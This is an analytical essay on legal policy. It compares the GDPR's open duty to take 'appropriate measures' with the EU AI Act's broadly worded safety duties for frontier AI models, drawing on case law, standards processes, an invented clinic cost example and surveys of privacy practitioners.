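# "Appropriate measures" in the GDPR and the EU AI Act: will frontier AI safety duties meet the same implementation problems?

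## What do the two laws require, and who fills in the details?

Legislators can write a safety duty by naming either a measure or an aim. "Encrypt customer records with algorithm X" names a measure, so engineers know what to build and inspectors know what to check. But the rule goes out of date once somebody breaks algorithm X, and it holds a hospital and a bakery to the same requirement. If the law instead says "ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk", it names an aim, and somebody still has to work out which safeguards achieve it. That wording can still apply when techniques change and can be adapted to each case, but nobody can tell from the statute alone whether a given system is good enough.

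Two European Union (EU) laws rely largely on stated aims. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations do with information about people. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, governs AI systems and the models they are built on, including the most capable ones, which the industry calls frontier models. Organisations have had eight years to find out what the GDPR's open wording requires of them. The AI Act's duties for frontier models have applied only since August 2025, so the GDPR is an obvious place to look for problems the AI Act may face.

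### The GDPR

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, such as a shop with a customer list, a hospital or a social network. A processor, such as a cloud host, handles data on a controller's behalf. National supervisory authorities enforce the law. Controllers have a precise deadline for notifying them of a data breach, 72 hours after becoming aware of it, according to the law firm Willkie's guide *Security of personal data under GDPR*.

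The duty to keep the data secure in the first place is less precise. Under *Article 32 Security of processing*, controllers and processors must implement "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to provide a level of security appropriate to the risk. Technical measures are safeguards in or around a system, such as access control; organisational measures include staff training and rules about who may open which file. The article lists some measures, including encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes that can be reversed only with separately held information), but requires even these only "as appropriate". When choosing measures, the organisation must consider the state of the art (the techniques currently available), cost, the kind of processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm.

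### The AI Act's two sets of duties

The AI Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a tool used for a particular purpose. The Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. It bans those at the highest level and sets its most detailed requirements for those at the next level, which it calls high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, among others.

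The Act, as quoted in the European Commission's questions and answers on the subject, defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. A firm that builds a CV-sorting tool on one of these models is the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for that system, while OpenAI or Google is responsible for the model.

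The Act classifies some GPAI models as having systemic risk. It defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company may contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do. The Commission may also designate further models itself. Article 51, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm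 DATUREX, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. GPAI models with systemic risk are the closest category in EU law to "frontier models". The threshold helps determine only who bears the duties, and the duties themselves contain no comparable number.

Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk have four duties on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to GPAI providers generally. They must evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, has a few lines on each duty and names one technique, adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke the model into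 dangerous behaviour. It does not set a level at which a risk counts as mitigated. Model developers must work out what counts as "adequate", much as data controllers must work out what counts as "appropriate" under the GDPR.

The duties for high-risk systems and those for GPAI models apply from different dates. An amendment adopted in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the gap by postponing the high-risk duties without changing the dates for GPAI models. The current dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act's provision on timing, are as follows.

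| Rules | Apply from | Date before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight AI practices | 2 February 2025 | same |
| Duties of GPAI providers | 2 August 2025 | same |
| Fines for GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | same |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | none (new rule) |
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
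| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

### Four ways to fill in an open duty

EU law offers four ways to decide which software, staff and tests are "appropriate" or "adequate". They differ mainly in how well they protect a company if an authority later disagrees with the decision.

By default, the company decides for itself which measures are appropriate. Under a recital to the GDPR (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law), the controller or processor should evaluate the risks of its own processing and implement measures to mitigate them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 32*, a law firm's copy of the provision). The AI Act also allows this. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025), an explainer on the Act's standards, notes that a provider may ignore official standards and work from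 its own reading of the law, with the help of handbooks or legal opinions. Such advice may be available sooner and fit the case better, but it has no official status, so the company must persuade the authority on the merits, possibly after something has already gone wrong. For frontier models, the Act explicitly requires a provider that follows neither a code of practice nor a harmonised standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

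Regulators can narrow the choice with guidance and with decisions in individual cases. Guidelines show how an authority interprets the law, but they do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU makes the final decision on what the law means. A fine or an order binds the company that receives it, and other companies study it to work out what is expected of them. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists five sets of Commission guidelines on the AI Act between February 2025 and July 2026, one of them still a draft. Three deal with what the law covers: the definition of an AI system, the scope of the duties on GPAI providers, and the classification of high-risk systems. These are more useful to a company unsure whether the Act applies to it than to one that knows it does and wants to know how much testing is enough.

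A code of practice covers the substance of these duties in more detail. It is a voluntary rulebook that GPAI providers can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the current code in consultation with industry and others, and it was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate for that purpose. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all GPAI providers, while its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the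 transparency and copyright duties.

The Code has modest legal weight. A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance only "until a harmonised standard is published", so this role is temporary. A recital to the European Union's 2026 amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The same amendment deleted a power that could have given the Code more weight. Under the original Article 56 (as copied at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission could approve a code by a formal act and give it "general validity within the Union". The GDPR's nearest equivalents, approved codes of conduct and certification schemes, are no stronger. An organisation may use them only as "an element by which to demonstrate compliance" (Article 32(3), also reproduced by DATUREX).

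A code of practice may also state aims without specifying the measures to achieve them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a report on how to interpret the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Its abstract describes a provision requiring providers to promote a healthy risk culture and "take appropriate measures" so that the responsible people approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way. The Code was supposed to fill in the detail, but this provision repeats the GDPR's phrase.

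### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard gives the strongest protection. It is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body adopts at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, do this work through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission first issues a standardisation request, which sets out the legal requirements the standards should cover. If the Commission finds that a finished standard reflects the law accurately, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

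That reference creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a product complying with the standard also complies with the law. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to the authority. For example, the Act requires the vendor of a CV-sorting tool to judge that the risk remaining after all safeguards is "acceptable". Pouget and colleagues note that a standard could settle to whom the risk must be acceptable and how to reach that judgement. The vendor could then follow the standard's procedure and rely on the presumption instead of defending its own answers to both questions, and an authority that still thought the tool unsafe would have to prove that it broke the law.

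Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. An authority with good enough evidence can also rebut it. A harmonised standard may still leave much to judgement. In food safety, experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million, and a non-expert can then apply it with a laboratory test. Pouget and colleagues think it unlikely that the experts writing the high-risk AI standards will find similar numbers, because the field is too varied and lacks long experience with settled products. They expect the standards to prescribe processes that take expertise to run. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* is consistent with this, since it describes the standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", which is closer to naming an aim than a measure. A company that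 follows such a standard still gets the presumption, whereas the GDPR offers data controllers no equivalent.

### No standard for frontier models is in preparation

The standards now being drafted will not tell frontier developers what to do, because the Commission's request for them, made in 2023 and updated in 2025, covers high-risk systems, in areas such as risk management, record keeping, human oversight and robustness. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one of these standards, on quality management, came out that month and that the rest were still under development. It also reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for GPAI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, does not list such a request either.

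The Act lets the Commission delay requesting standards for GPAI models. Article 40 requires it to request standards covering all the high-risk requirements, but standards covering the GPAI duties only "as applicable". The 2026 amendment gave the standards bodies the further task of helping companies comply with the AI Act and EU product law together, but only for high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission had chosen to test the Code of Practice first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030 as a result.

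The duties on high-risk systems, for which standards are being prepared, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The duties on frontier models have applied since August 2025, although no standard has been requested for them. EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were delayed. They did not do the same for GPAI models, probably because the Code already existed, though the recitals to the amendment give no reason. For now, a frontier developer works from the brief text of Article 55 and, if it has signed, from the Code. Enforcement has already begun on this basis. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, gained its powers to enforce these duties.

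## How does the GDPR decide whether a measure is "appropriate"?

Two articles of the GDPR contain most of the duty to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures". Article 32 covers the security of personal data. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, covers how an organisation builds and configures the systems that handle the data. Both list the same factors to consider, without specifying how much weight each should get.

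### The wording of Article 32

The sentence that sets out the duty in *Article 32 Security of processing* uses the word "appropriate" three times: of the measures, of the level of security they must reach, and of the four examples it lists. An organisation therefore has to judge all three. In doing so it must take into account:

- the state of the art
- the costs of implementation
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing
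- the likelihood and severity of the risk to people's rights and freedoms

Only the first of the four examples, pseudonymisation and encryption, consists of techniques an engineer can implement. The second is the ability to keep systems confidential, intact, available and resilient, and the third is the ability to restore access to the data in good time after a physical or technical incident. The fourth is a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. The article does not specify an encryption algorithm, a maximum recovery time or an interval between tests.

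Article 32(2) lists the events to guard against, including accidental loss and destruction, such as from a flood in a server room, as well as unauthorised access. Article 32(4) adds that staff with access to the data may process them only on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise.

The relevant risk is to the people in the database, so a leak of medical records may be severe even if it costs the clinic nothing. In *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation*, Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski (2025) interpret "likelihood and severity" as the usual security engineering formula, in which risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its impact. They also observe that the GDPR does not acknowledge acceptable or residual risk, meaning the risk that people knowingly tolerate or that remains after all safeguards. An engineer would need a figure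 for this risk to design to a target.

### How Article 25 differs

Under Article 25(1), the controller must implement measures designed to put the GDPR's data protection principles into effect. These principles include transparency, fairness, accuracy, and collecting no more data than the purpose needs. Under Article 25(2), the controller must set defaults so that the system processes only the data necessary for each purpose. This limits how much data the system collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

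The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, explains the article in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). One example is an online bookshop. If a customer pays up front, the shop does not need their date of birth or phone number and normally cannot make those fields compulsory. For an e-book, it does not need their address either.

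| | Article 25 | Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Controllers | Controllers and processors |
| What it protects | All the data protection principles and people's rights | The security of the data |
| Aim of the measures | Putting the principles into effect | A level of security appropriate to the risk |
| When to make the judgement | When choosing the means of processing, and again during processing | No moment stated, but regular testing is one of the examples |

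The two articles overlap because security is itself one of the principles. Ruohonen and colleagues report that scholars debate whether it is possible to separate them. The Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch notes that the EDPB's guidelines do not explain how design duties, security and accountability relate. A single measure, such as limiting who can open a file, often helps meet both articles' requirements.

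The difference in who has the duty matters more. A cloud host that stores patient records is a processor, so Article 32 binds it directly. A company that only writes and sells the software is neither a controller nor a processor, so neither Article 25 nor Article 32 binds it, even though it made most of the design decisions. The EDPB responds by telling controllers not to choose suppliers whose systems do not support compliance, because the controllers will have to answer for what is missing.

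The duty to take appropriate measures starts when an organisation chooses its means of processing. According to the EDPB, this includes the purchase of software and hardware, when changes still cost little. The duty continues for as long as the processing does, and it covers systems older than the GDPR. An organisation that cannot make an old system comply may not use it for personal data.

### Cost, context and risk

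The EDPB wrote its guidelines about Article 25, but it wants organisations to interpret the shared factors consistently across the GDPR, including in Article 32.

Cost includes staff time as well as money. A controller need not spend a disproportionate amount when a cheaper measure is also effective. But the EDPB does not accept cost as a reason for leaving out data protection, and the chosen measures must prevent violations of the principles "independent of cost". On this reading, a controller may use cost only to choose among measures that are already good enough. Article 32 is less strict because it lists cost beside risk as something to take into account. A reader could fairly conclude that it does not require a very expensive safeguard against a small risk.

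The words "nature, scope, context and purposes" describe the processing. Nature means its inherent characteristics, such as whether it involves health data or automated decisions. Scope is its size and range, and context is the circumstances, including what people expect to happen to their data. Purposes are what the controller wants to achieve.

To address risk, the controller has to identify what could go wrong for people, estimate how likely and how severe it is, and choose measures that effectively reduce it. The EDPB suggests that the controller show the effect with performance indicators, such as the share of false alarms or the time taken to answer requests from the public. The controller can instead use expert assessments or explain in writing why the measures should work. Because the controller chooses both the measure and the indicator, two clinics with the same software could report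 success using quite different indicators.

### What "state of the art" means

Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz (2022) point out in *SMART* that the GDPR, the EU's 2016 directive on network security and its telecoms code all refer to the "state of the art" without defining it. They turn to German law, where scholars place the term on a three-level scale.

| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Techniques that have stood the test of practice and that most experts accept, even if better ones exist |
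| State of the art | At least the best technique available to the operator |
| State of science and technology | The latest scientific knowledge, whether or not it is technically feasible yet |

The EDPB suggests the same scale in a footnote, citing the German Federal Constitutional Court's Kalkar decision of 1978. The EDPB places the state of the art at the level of the product or technique on the market that best achieves the objective.

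These two descriptions of the middle level differ slightly. The EDPB refers to the market as a whole, while Kumari and colleagues refer to the individual operator, because they take the idea from German environmental statutes that weigh a measure's expense against its benefit. Those statutes include cost in the definition of the state of the art, but the GDPR treats it as a separate factor, so anyone who borrows the German definition risks counting cost twice.

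The scale also shows that a company proves little by following an industry standard. German lawyers presume, unless someone shows otherwise, that technical standards such as the DIN norms reflect the generally accepted rules, which is the lowest level. The EDPB goes somewhat further, accepting that recognised standards may indicate the state of the art, and tells controllers to take them into account where they offer a high level of protection. But it still requires the controller to check that the measures suit its own processing.

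The standard changes over time because techniques move down the scale. A method that has worked only in a laboratory is at the top. It can become the state of the art when a vendor sells it in a usable product, and after years of ordinary use most experts take it for granted. The EDPB warns that a measure that once gave adequate protection may no longer do so, and that failing to keep up can itself breach Article 25. It applies this to organisational measures too, such as staff training.

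Changes in use can have a similar effect. Kumari and colleagues give the example of ImageMagick, an image-editing program from 1987. It originally ran on a standalone computer and handled the user's own files. Developers later built it into web services, where it processes files from anyone on the internet, sometimes with privileged access to the server. By the time Kumari and colleagues wrote, people had filed more than 600 vulnerability reports about it. An assessment from its early years would have been of very little use to a web developer.

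Both articles require organisations to take the state of the art "into account", along with the other factors they list, but not to buy the best product on the market. Ruohonen and colleagues describe the word "appropriate" as giving flexibility and "the state of the art" as constraining it, since safeguards should not be outdated or otherwise insecure. A bakery with a list of cake orders may reasonably use less than the best software, but it would have more trouble defending software that its maker stopped updating years ago.

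### What a breach proves

According to the law firm Goodwin's *EU Court Of Justice Confirms GDPR Security Measures Can Be "Appropriate"* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of these security duties in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21). The ruling came in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply.

In July 2019 Bulgarian media revealed that attackers had broken into the IT system of the country's National Revenue Agency, and that personal data from it were online. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, known as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to adopt security measures. On appeal,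 Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

Its first question was whether a successful attack is enough to show that the measures were not appropriate. The CJEU answered that it is not, because the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk rather than eliminating it. The CJEU also reasoned that a controller must be able to demonstrate that its measures comply, and that this duty would be pointless if every breach proved that they did not. So the law tolerates some remaining risk, although neither the text nor the judgment specifies how much. But the CJEU also said that the measures must aim to avoid any breach "in so far as it is at all possible", which, taken literally, would leave little room to consider cost.

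A national court must judge the measures in two stages. It first identifies the risks of a breach and their possible consequences for people, including how likely and severe they are. It then asks whether the measures suit those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court must look beyond the controller's intentions. It has to examine what the measures consist of, how the controller applied them and how they affected security in practice, so a good written policy that nobody follows would fail.

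The controller bears the burden of proving that its security measures were appropriate. The Sofia court had expected VB to show what was wrong with the agency's security, but the CJEU rejected this approach. It reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that the measures were inadequate, and that placing the burden on controllers gives them a reason to take precautions. The agency, unlike VB, also knew what its measures were.

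The Bulgarian court had also asked whether an expert's report was necessary and sufficient evidence. The CJEU rejected both as general rules. A court might not need a report if it has other evidence, such as a recent review by an independent authority. It also cannot infer from a favourable report alone that the measures were appropriate, because it must make its own objective assessment. A company therefore cannot be certain that a court will find its measures appropriate just because a consultant approved its system.

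The controller also cannot avoid paying compensation merely by showing that criminals carried out the attack. It must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, for example because any failing on its part had no causal link to the damage.

Six weeks later, in *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (C-687/21, 2024), the CJEU applied the same reasoning to a much smaller accident. A man bought a household appliance on credit at a Saturn electronics shop in Germany. At the collection counter another customer jumped the queue, and the staff gave that customer the appliance and the buyer's contract, which showed his address, employer, income and bank details. An employee recovered both within half an hour. The buyer rejected an offer of free delivery as inadequate compensation and sued.

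The CJEU held that such a mistake can indicate that the shop's measures were not appropriate, since it may come from negligence or poor organisation. But the mistake alone does not prove this, and the court hearing the case must consider all the evidence the shop offers in its defence. The buyer had to prove that he had suffered damage, and a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough.

The CJEU did not decide in either case whether the defendant's measures had been appropriate, because when a national court refers a question, the CJEU interprets the law and leaves the facts to that court. The German judge had already thought of better arrangements, such as sending the contract to the counter internally instead of handing it to the customer, but the CJEU did not rule on whether Saturn should have adopted them. Controllers learned how a court will examine their choice of measures, but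 they still had no example of measures that had passed that examination.

### A clinic chooses its safeguards

In this invented example, a clinic with 12,000 patients is replacing its patient database, and a supplier offers three packages.

| Package | Safeguards | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | One shared password per department, unencrypted records, nightly backup to a disk beside the server | €5,000 |
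| Middle | Personal accounts with two-step login, access only to the files of patients one is treating, encryption, access logs, off-site backup with a restore test every quarter, staff training | €25,000 |
| Full | The middle package plus a separate network for the database, round-the-clock intrusion monitoring, and extra encryption of diagnoses with the keys in dedicated hardware | €75,000 |

The factors rule out the basic package, and two competent assessors would be unlikely to disagree about this. The records contain health data, so a leak could do severe harm. A shared password lets a receptionist read psychiatric notes, and no log would show who had opened them. In the EDPB's hospital example, only the medical staff treating the patient have access by default. A fire would destroy both the server and the backup, leaving the clinic without the ability to restore data, which Article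 32 lists. The better safeguards are ordinary commercial products, and the middle package costs an extra €20,000 a year, or about €1.70 per patient.

They could easily disagree about whether the clinic needs the full package, which costs another €50,000 a year. One way to decide is to estimate how much harm it would prevent. Let *p* be the yearly probability that somebody steals the whole database with the middle package in place, *q* the probability with the full package, and *h* the average harm to a patient in euros. The extra spending prevents more harm than it costs if

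(*p* − *q*) × 12,000 × *h* > 50,000.

Suppose *h* is €500, close to what VB asked for in Bulgaria. The first assessor thinks the full package would cut the yearly probability of theft from 2% under the middle package to 0.5%. That would prevent €90,000 of expected harm a year, so the clinic should buy it. The second assessor also estimates 0.5% for the full package, but 1% for the middle one. The full package would then prevent only €30,000 of expected harm a year, so the clinic should not buy it.

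The assessors cannot tell from the clinic's history who is right. Ten years without a theft would have a probability of about 82% if the yearly risk were 2%, and about 90% if it were 1%. The value of *h* is just as uncertain. If the second assessor raised it to €2,000 because some patients keep their conditions secret from their families or employers, the expected benefit would be €120,000 and the recommendation would change.

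The assessors might also disagree about whether to do this calculation, since neither the GDPR nor the CJEU prescribes it. Someone who follows the EDPB on cost would object that the clinic must first establish whether the middle package is effective. If it is, the clinic may choose it because it is cheaper, but the €50,000 cannot justify choosing an ineffective package. However, the GDPR does not set the probability of theft at which a package stops being effective, so this assessor has to make the same uncertain judgement at an earlier step.

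Official examples do not settle the matter either. In another of its cases, the EDPB describes a company that copies many patient records to a dedicated server for quality checks. The company separates the network, installs intrusion detection, encrypts individual columns of data and keeps the keys in security modules. The first assessor could cite this case to support the full package. The second could reply that a company making bulk copies for a new purpose creates a different risk from a clinic treating its own patients, and that the EDPB calls its examples neither exhaustive nor binding.

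If the clinic buys the middle package and someone steals the data two years later, the clinic would have to prove under the CJEU's test that its choice suited the risk. Its best evidence would be a dated risk assessment, its reasons for rejecting the full package, and the results of the restore tests. If the doctors had been sharing one account to save time, the court would have to consider that, regardless of what the purchase contract promised. The clinic would also have to show that it had reviewed its decision since the purchase. If round-the-clock monitoring had since fallen to a tenth of its price, the second assessor's original reasoning would no longer support leaving it out.

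### The case for open wording, and the complaint against it

The main argument for this kind of wording is that it does not go out of date when a technique fails. If the law listed approved products instead, then until the list was amended, a company could comply while using a product known to be insecure. Kumari and colleagues add, following earlier scholarship, that a changing standard may encourage innovation, because controllers must keep adapting their safeguards.

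Open wording also suits organisations of every size, but the EDPB states that Article 25 does not lower the threshold for small and medium-sized companies. The duty varies with the processing, so a two-person practice that holds HIV test results may need stronger safeguards than a chain of bakeries.

The complaint against open wording is also strongest for small organisations, because they must decide which measures are appropriate, as large ones do, but have fewer people who can make that judgement. The EDPB advises them to assess risks early, start with small processing operations, use partners with a good record, read the guidance, talk to the authorities and get professional help. This is sensible, but much of it means relying on outside expertise, and a clinic with 12,000 patients may pay nearly as much for that advice as one with 100,000.

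Kumari and colleagues, who write as engineers as well as lawyers, also object that software designers have to decide whether a technology is suitable, but the law gives them no way to measure suitability. They argue that this mismatch can lead to breaches of the law and to systems with weaker protection than was possible. Ruohonen and colleagues point out that a company selling a standard product may not know who will use it or for what, which makes the risk hard to analyse.

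Organisations also find out late whether their measures were appropriate. The CJEU ruled more than four years after the attack on the Bulgarian agency, and even then it only sent the question back to a Bulgarian court with instructions on how to decide it. Any official verdict on an organisation's measures is likely to come after an incident, when the weak point is obvious. The CJEU reduced this problem by ruling that a breach alone does not prove a violation, but the controller must still defend its measures to people who know how they failed.

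Open wording is much easier to defend against a fixed and exhaustive list of measures, which few critics would want, than against a published minimum for common situations, such as personal accounts and off-site backups for every medical practice. The authorities could update such a minimum without amending the regulation, and it would have ruled out the clinic's basic package without an assessor. The EDPB accepts that baselines, best practices and standards can be useful tools, but insists that controllers must still assess the risk case by case and verify that the measures work. A clinic that had adopted every measure in the minimum would therefore still have to show that they were enough for its own patients.

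## What happened when practitioners had to choose the measures?

Real professionals may disagree about what they are looking for, whereas the two assessors in the clinic example disagreed only about numbers. For *Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures*, Klymenko, Kosenkov and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 lawyers, engineers and others who work on privacy compliance, and asked what they understood by the "technical measures" that privacy laws require. Some described anything that reduces risk, including organisational processes. Others named products, such as encryption or an intrusion detection system, and others began with the data and asked what the company does with them. The lawyers were more likely to name particular technologies, while the engineers tended to talk about how much interpretation the term needs. All of them had received the questions in advance, so surprise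 does not explain the differences.

A year later, *Identifying Practical Challenges in the Implementation of Technical Measures* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2023) listed 33 challenges and tested them in a survey of 25 privacy professionals. Only the survey is new evidence, because the two papers use the same interviews. Their participant tables list the same 16 people, with interview lengths that match to the minute. Thirteen survey respondents worked in legal roles and 12 in technical ones, and 76% came from organisations with more than 200 employees. About 23 people responded to each of the statements below, which are shortened.

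| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy regulations leave much of the interpretation to me | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| My answer to that statement describes the best state of things | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| No solid technical framework for privacy compliance exists | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Measures can be challenging, depending on the systems involved | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy compliance can be a grey area | 19 | 3 | 1 |
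| Technical measures are largely a financial matter | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| At the core is a risk assessment, which depends on organisational culture | at least 13 | 4 | 1 |

The respondents agreed most about what Klymenko and colleagues call the "it depends" problem: the right measure varies with the data, the systems and the organisation. Only 10 of 23 agreed about the missing technical framework, though the paper treats their answers as confirmation. At least five of the 14 respondents who had to interpret the law for themselves did not mind doing so. Most of the survey's statements also assert a problem, and people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, so a narrow majority is weak evidence that the problem exists.

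These answers, together with studies of software developers, suggest that practitioners have difficulty choosing a measure, translating between lawyers and engineers, proving that a measure is enough, and keeping it up to date. Vague wording contributes to some of these difficulties much more than to others.

### Choosing a measure

Open-source developers complain about the GDPR's wording. Anyone may use and change their code, and companies build much of it into products that handle personal data. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (Franke, Liang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 56 of these developers, and ten named vague requirements as the biggest challenge. One could not tell how long to keep data, or what counted as personally identifiable information. Another 11 named data management. Four singled out the right to erasure, under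 which people can have their data deleted. This right is often hard to implement technically. One developer described having to erase a user's data while continuing to process results that depended on them.

Franke and colleagues also compared 15,731 proposed code changes that mentioned the GDPR with the same number from the same projects that did not. The median GDPR change added 57 lines of code, compared with 19 for the others, and stayed open for 418 days, compared with less than two. But the effect sizes were small, and the comparison cannot show that vagueness caused the extra work, because a very precise law could require just as much code.

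Earlier interviews suggest a more basic problem, which is that many developers did not know the GDPR. Of the six developers interviewed for *Why are Developers Struggling to Put GDPR into Practice* (Alhazmi and Arachchilage, 2020), five did not know the law and four lacked techniques for applying it. A larger study, *I'm all Ears!* (Alhazmi and Arachchilage, 2021), asked developers how they would build an online health service and analysed 20 of the interviews. Seventeen developers were unfamiliar with the GDPR, 16 lacked guidelines, 14 lacked techniques, and nine said they cared more about what the software had to do. The law's wording cannot have confused the 17 who did not know it, and the three who did were the only ones from Europe.

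One result from those interviews does fit the complaint about vagueness. Almost all the developers could suggest ways to keep data confidential and intact, such as encryption, but nine had no idea how to apply storage limitation, the principle that an organisation should not keep data longer than it needs them. The GDPR names encryption but leaves the organisation to work out how long it needs the data. However, developers also learn about encryption from ordinary security work, so the difference may come from their training.

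*GDPRShield* (2025), a paper about support for developers in small and medium-sized firms, cites a 2019 survey in which 22% of small European organisations used no technical measures to protect personal data. The vagueness of "appropriate measures" is a poor explanation for this, because Article 32 gives encryption and pseudonymisation as examples. *GDPRShield* points instead to a lack of privacy expertise.

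These are all things that people told researchers. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, watched 30 professional developers at work. In a laboratory, each had about five hours to extend an app through which patients book doctors and share their health records. Three of the tasks raised privacy issues:

- deleting a patient's data, including the copies in the backups
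- letting doctors search for past treatments without opening every patient's records to them
- emailing advertisements, but only to users who had consented

The researchers randomly assigned the developers to three groups of ten. The first group heard nothing about privacy. The second got instructions to comply with privacy rules, and the third got the same instructions and could also ask a privacy expert questions by chat.

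| Group | Fully compliant solutions | Partly compliant solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions about privacy | 1 of 30 | 2 |
| Instructions | 3 of 29 | 3 |
| Instructions and expert | 7 of 30 | 1 |

Of the 90 possible solutions, 79 were not fully compliant, including tasks the developers did not finish. Many of the developers could still say what was wrong. In interviews afterwards, 28 of the 30 said that patient data should not simply be available to every doctor, yet only six had built a search that fully prevented this. Ten mentioned that the backups needed deleting too, but only two had done it properly. Twenty-two brought up consent for the advertisements, and two had built a check for it. Some of this awareness may be hindsight, since the interviewers went back over each task with them.

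The developers' own explanations were mostly practical. Fourteen mentioned technical inexperience, such as unfamiliarity with the tools, six mentioned inexperience with privacy, and four mentioned a lack of time. Ten pointed to flaws already in the app, which they did not think they were responsible for fixing. A few complained about legal language and wanted clear dos and don'ts. But most of the 30 already believed that advertising needs consent, so they had no vague standard left to interpret.

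Vague wording is therefore part of why choosing measures is difficult, mainly for people who know the law and face an unusual case. The failures that Horstmann and colleagues observed had more to do with a lack of skill and time, and with the habit of getting the software to work first.

### Translating between lawyers and engineers

In the organisations that Klymenko and colleagues studied, the job of turning a legal aim into an engineering task often fell to people they call go-betweens. These include the data protection officer, who is usually closer to the law, and the privacy engineer, who is closer to the technology. The GDPR requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer. An architect at a large German software company described asking the data protection officer whether a certain technology met a legal requirement.

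Many interviewees wanted more or better contact between the two professions. Two of the go-betweens disagreed. One, a privacy engineer, thought the lawyers would not know how to do the job, and the other thought data protection officers already connected the two.

In the survey by Klymenko and colleagues, 16 of 23 respondents thought that the other profession lacked knowledge of the respondent's field, and 12 of them agreed strongly. But 19 of 23 said that legal support was readily available, and only five of 21 found dealing with the other profession slow or frustrating. Most respondents worked for large organisations. They could easily reach a lawyer, but the two might not understand each other's work.

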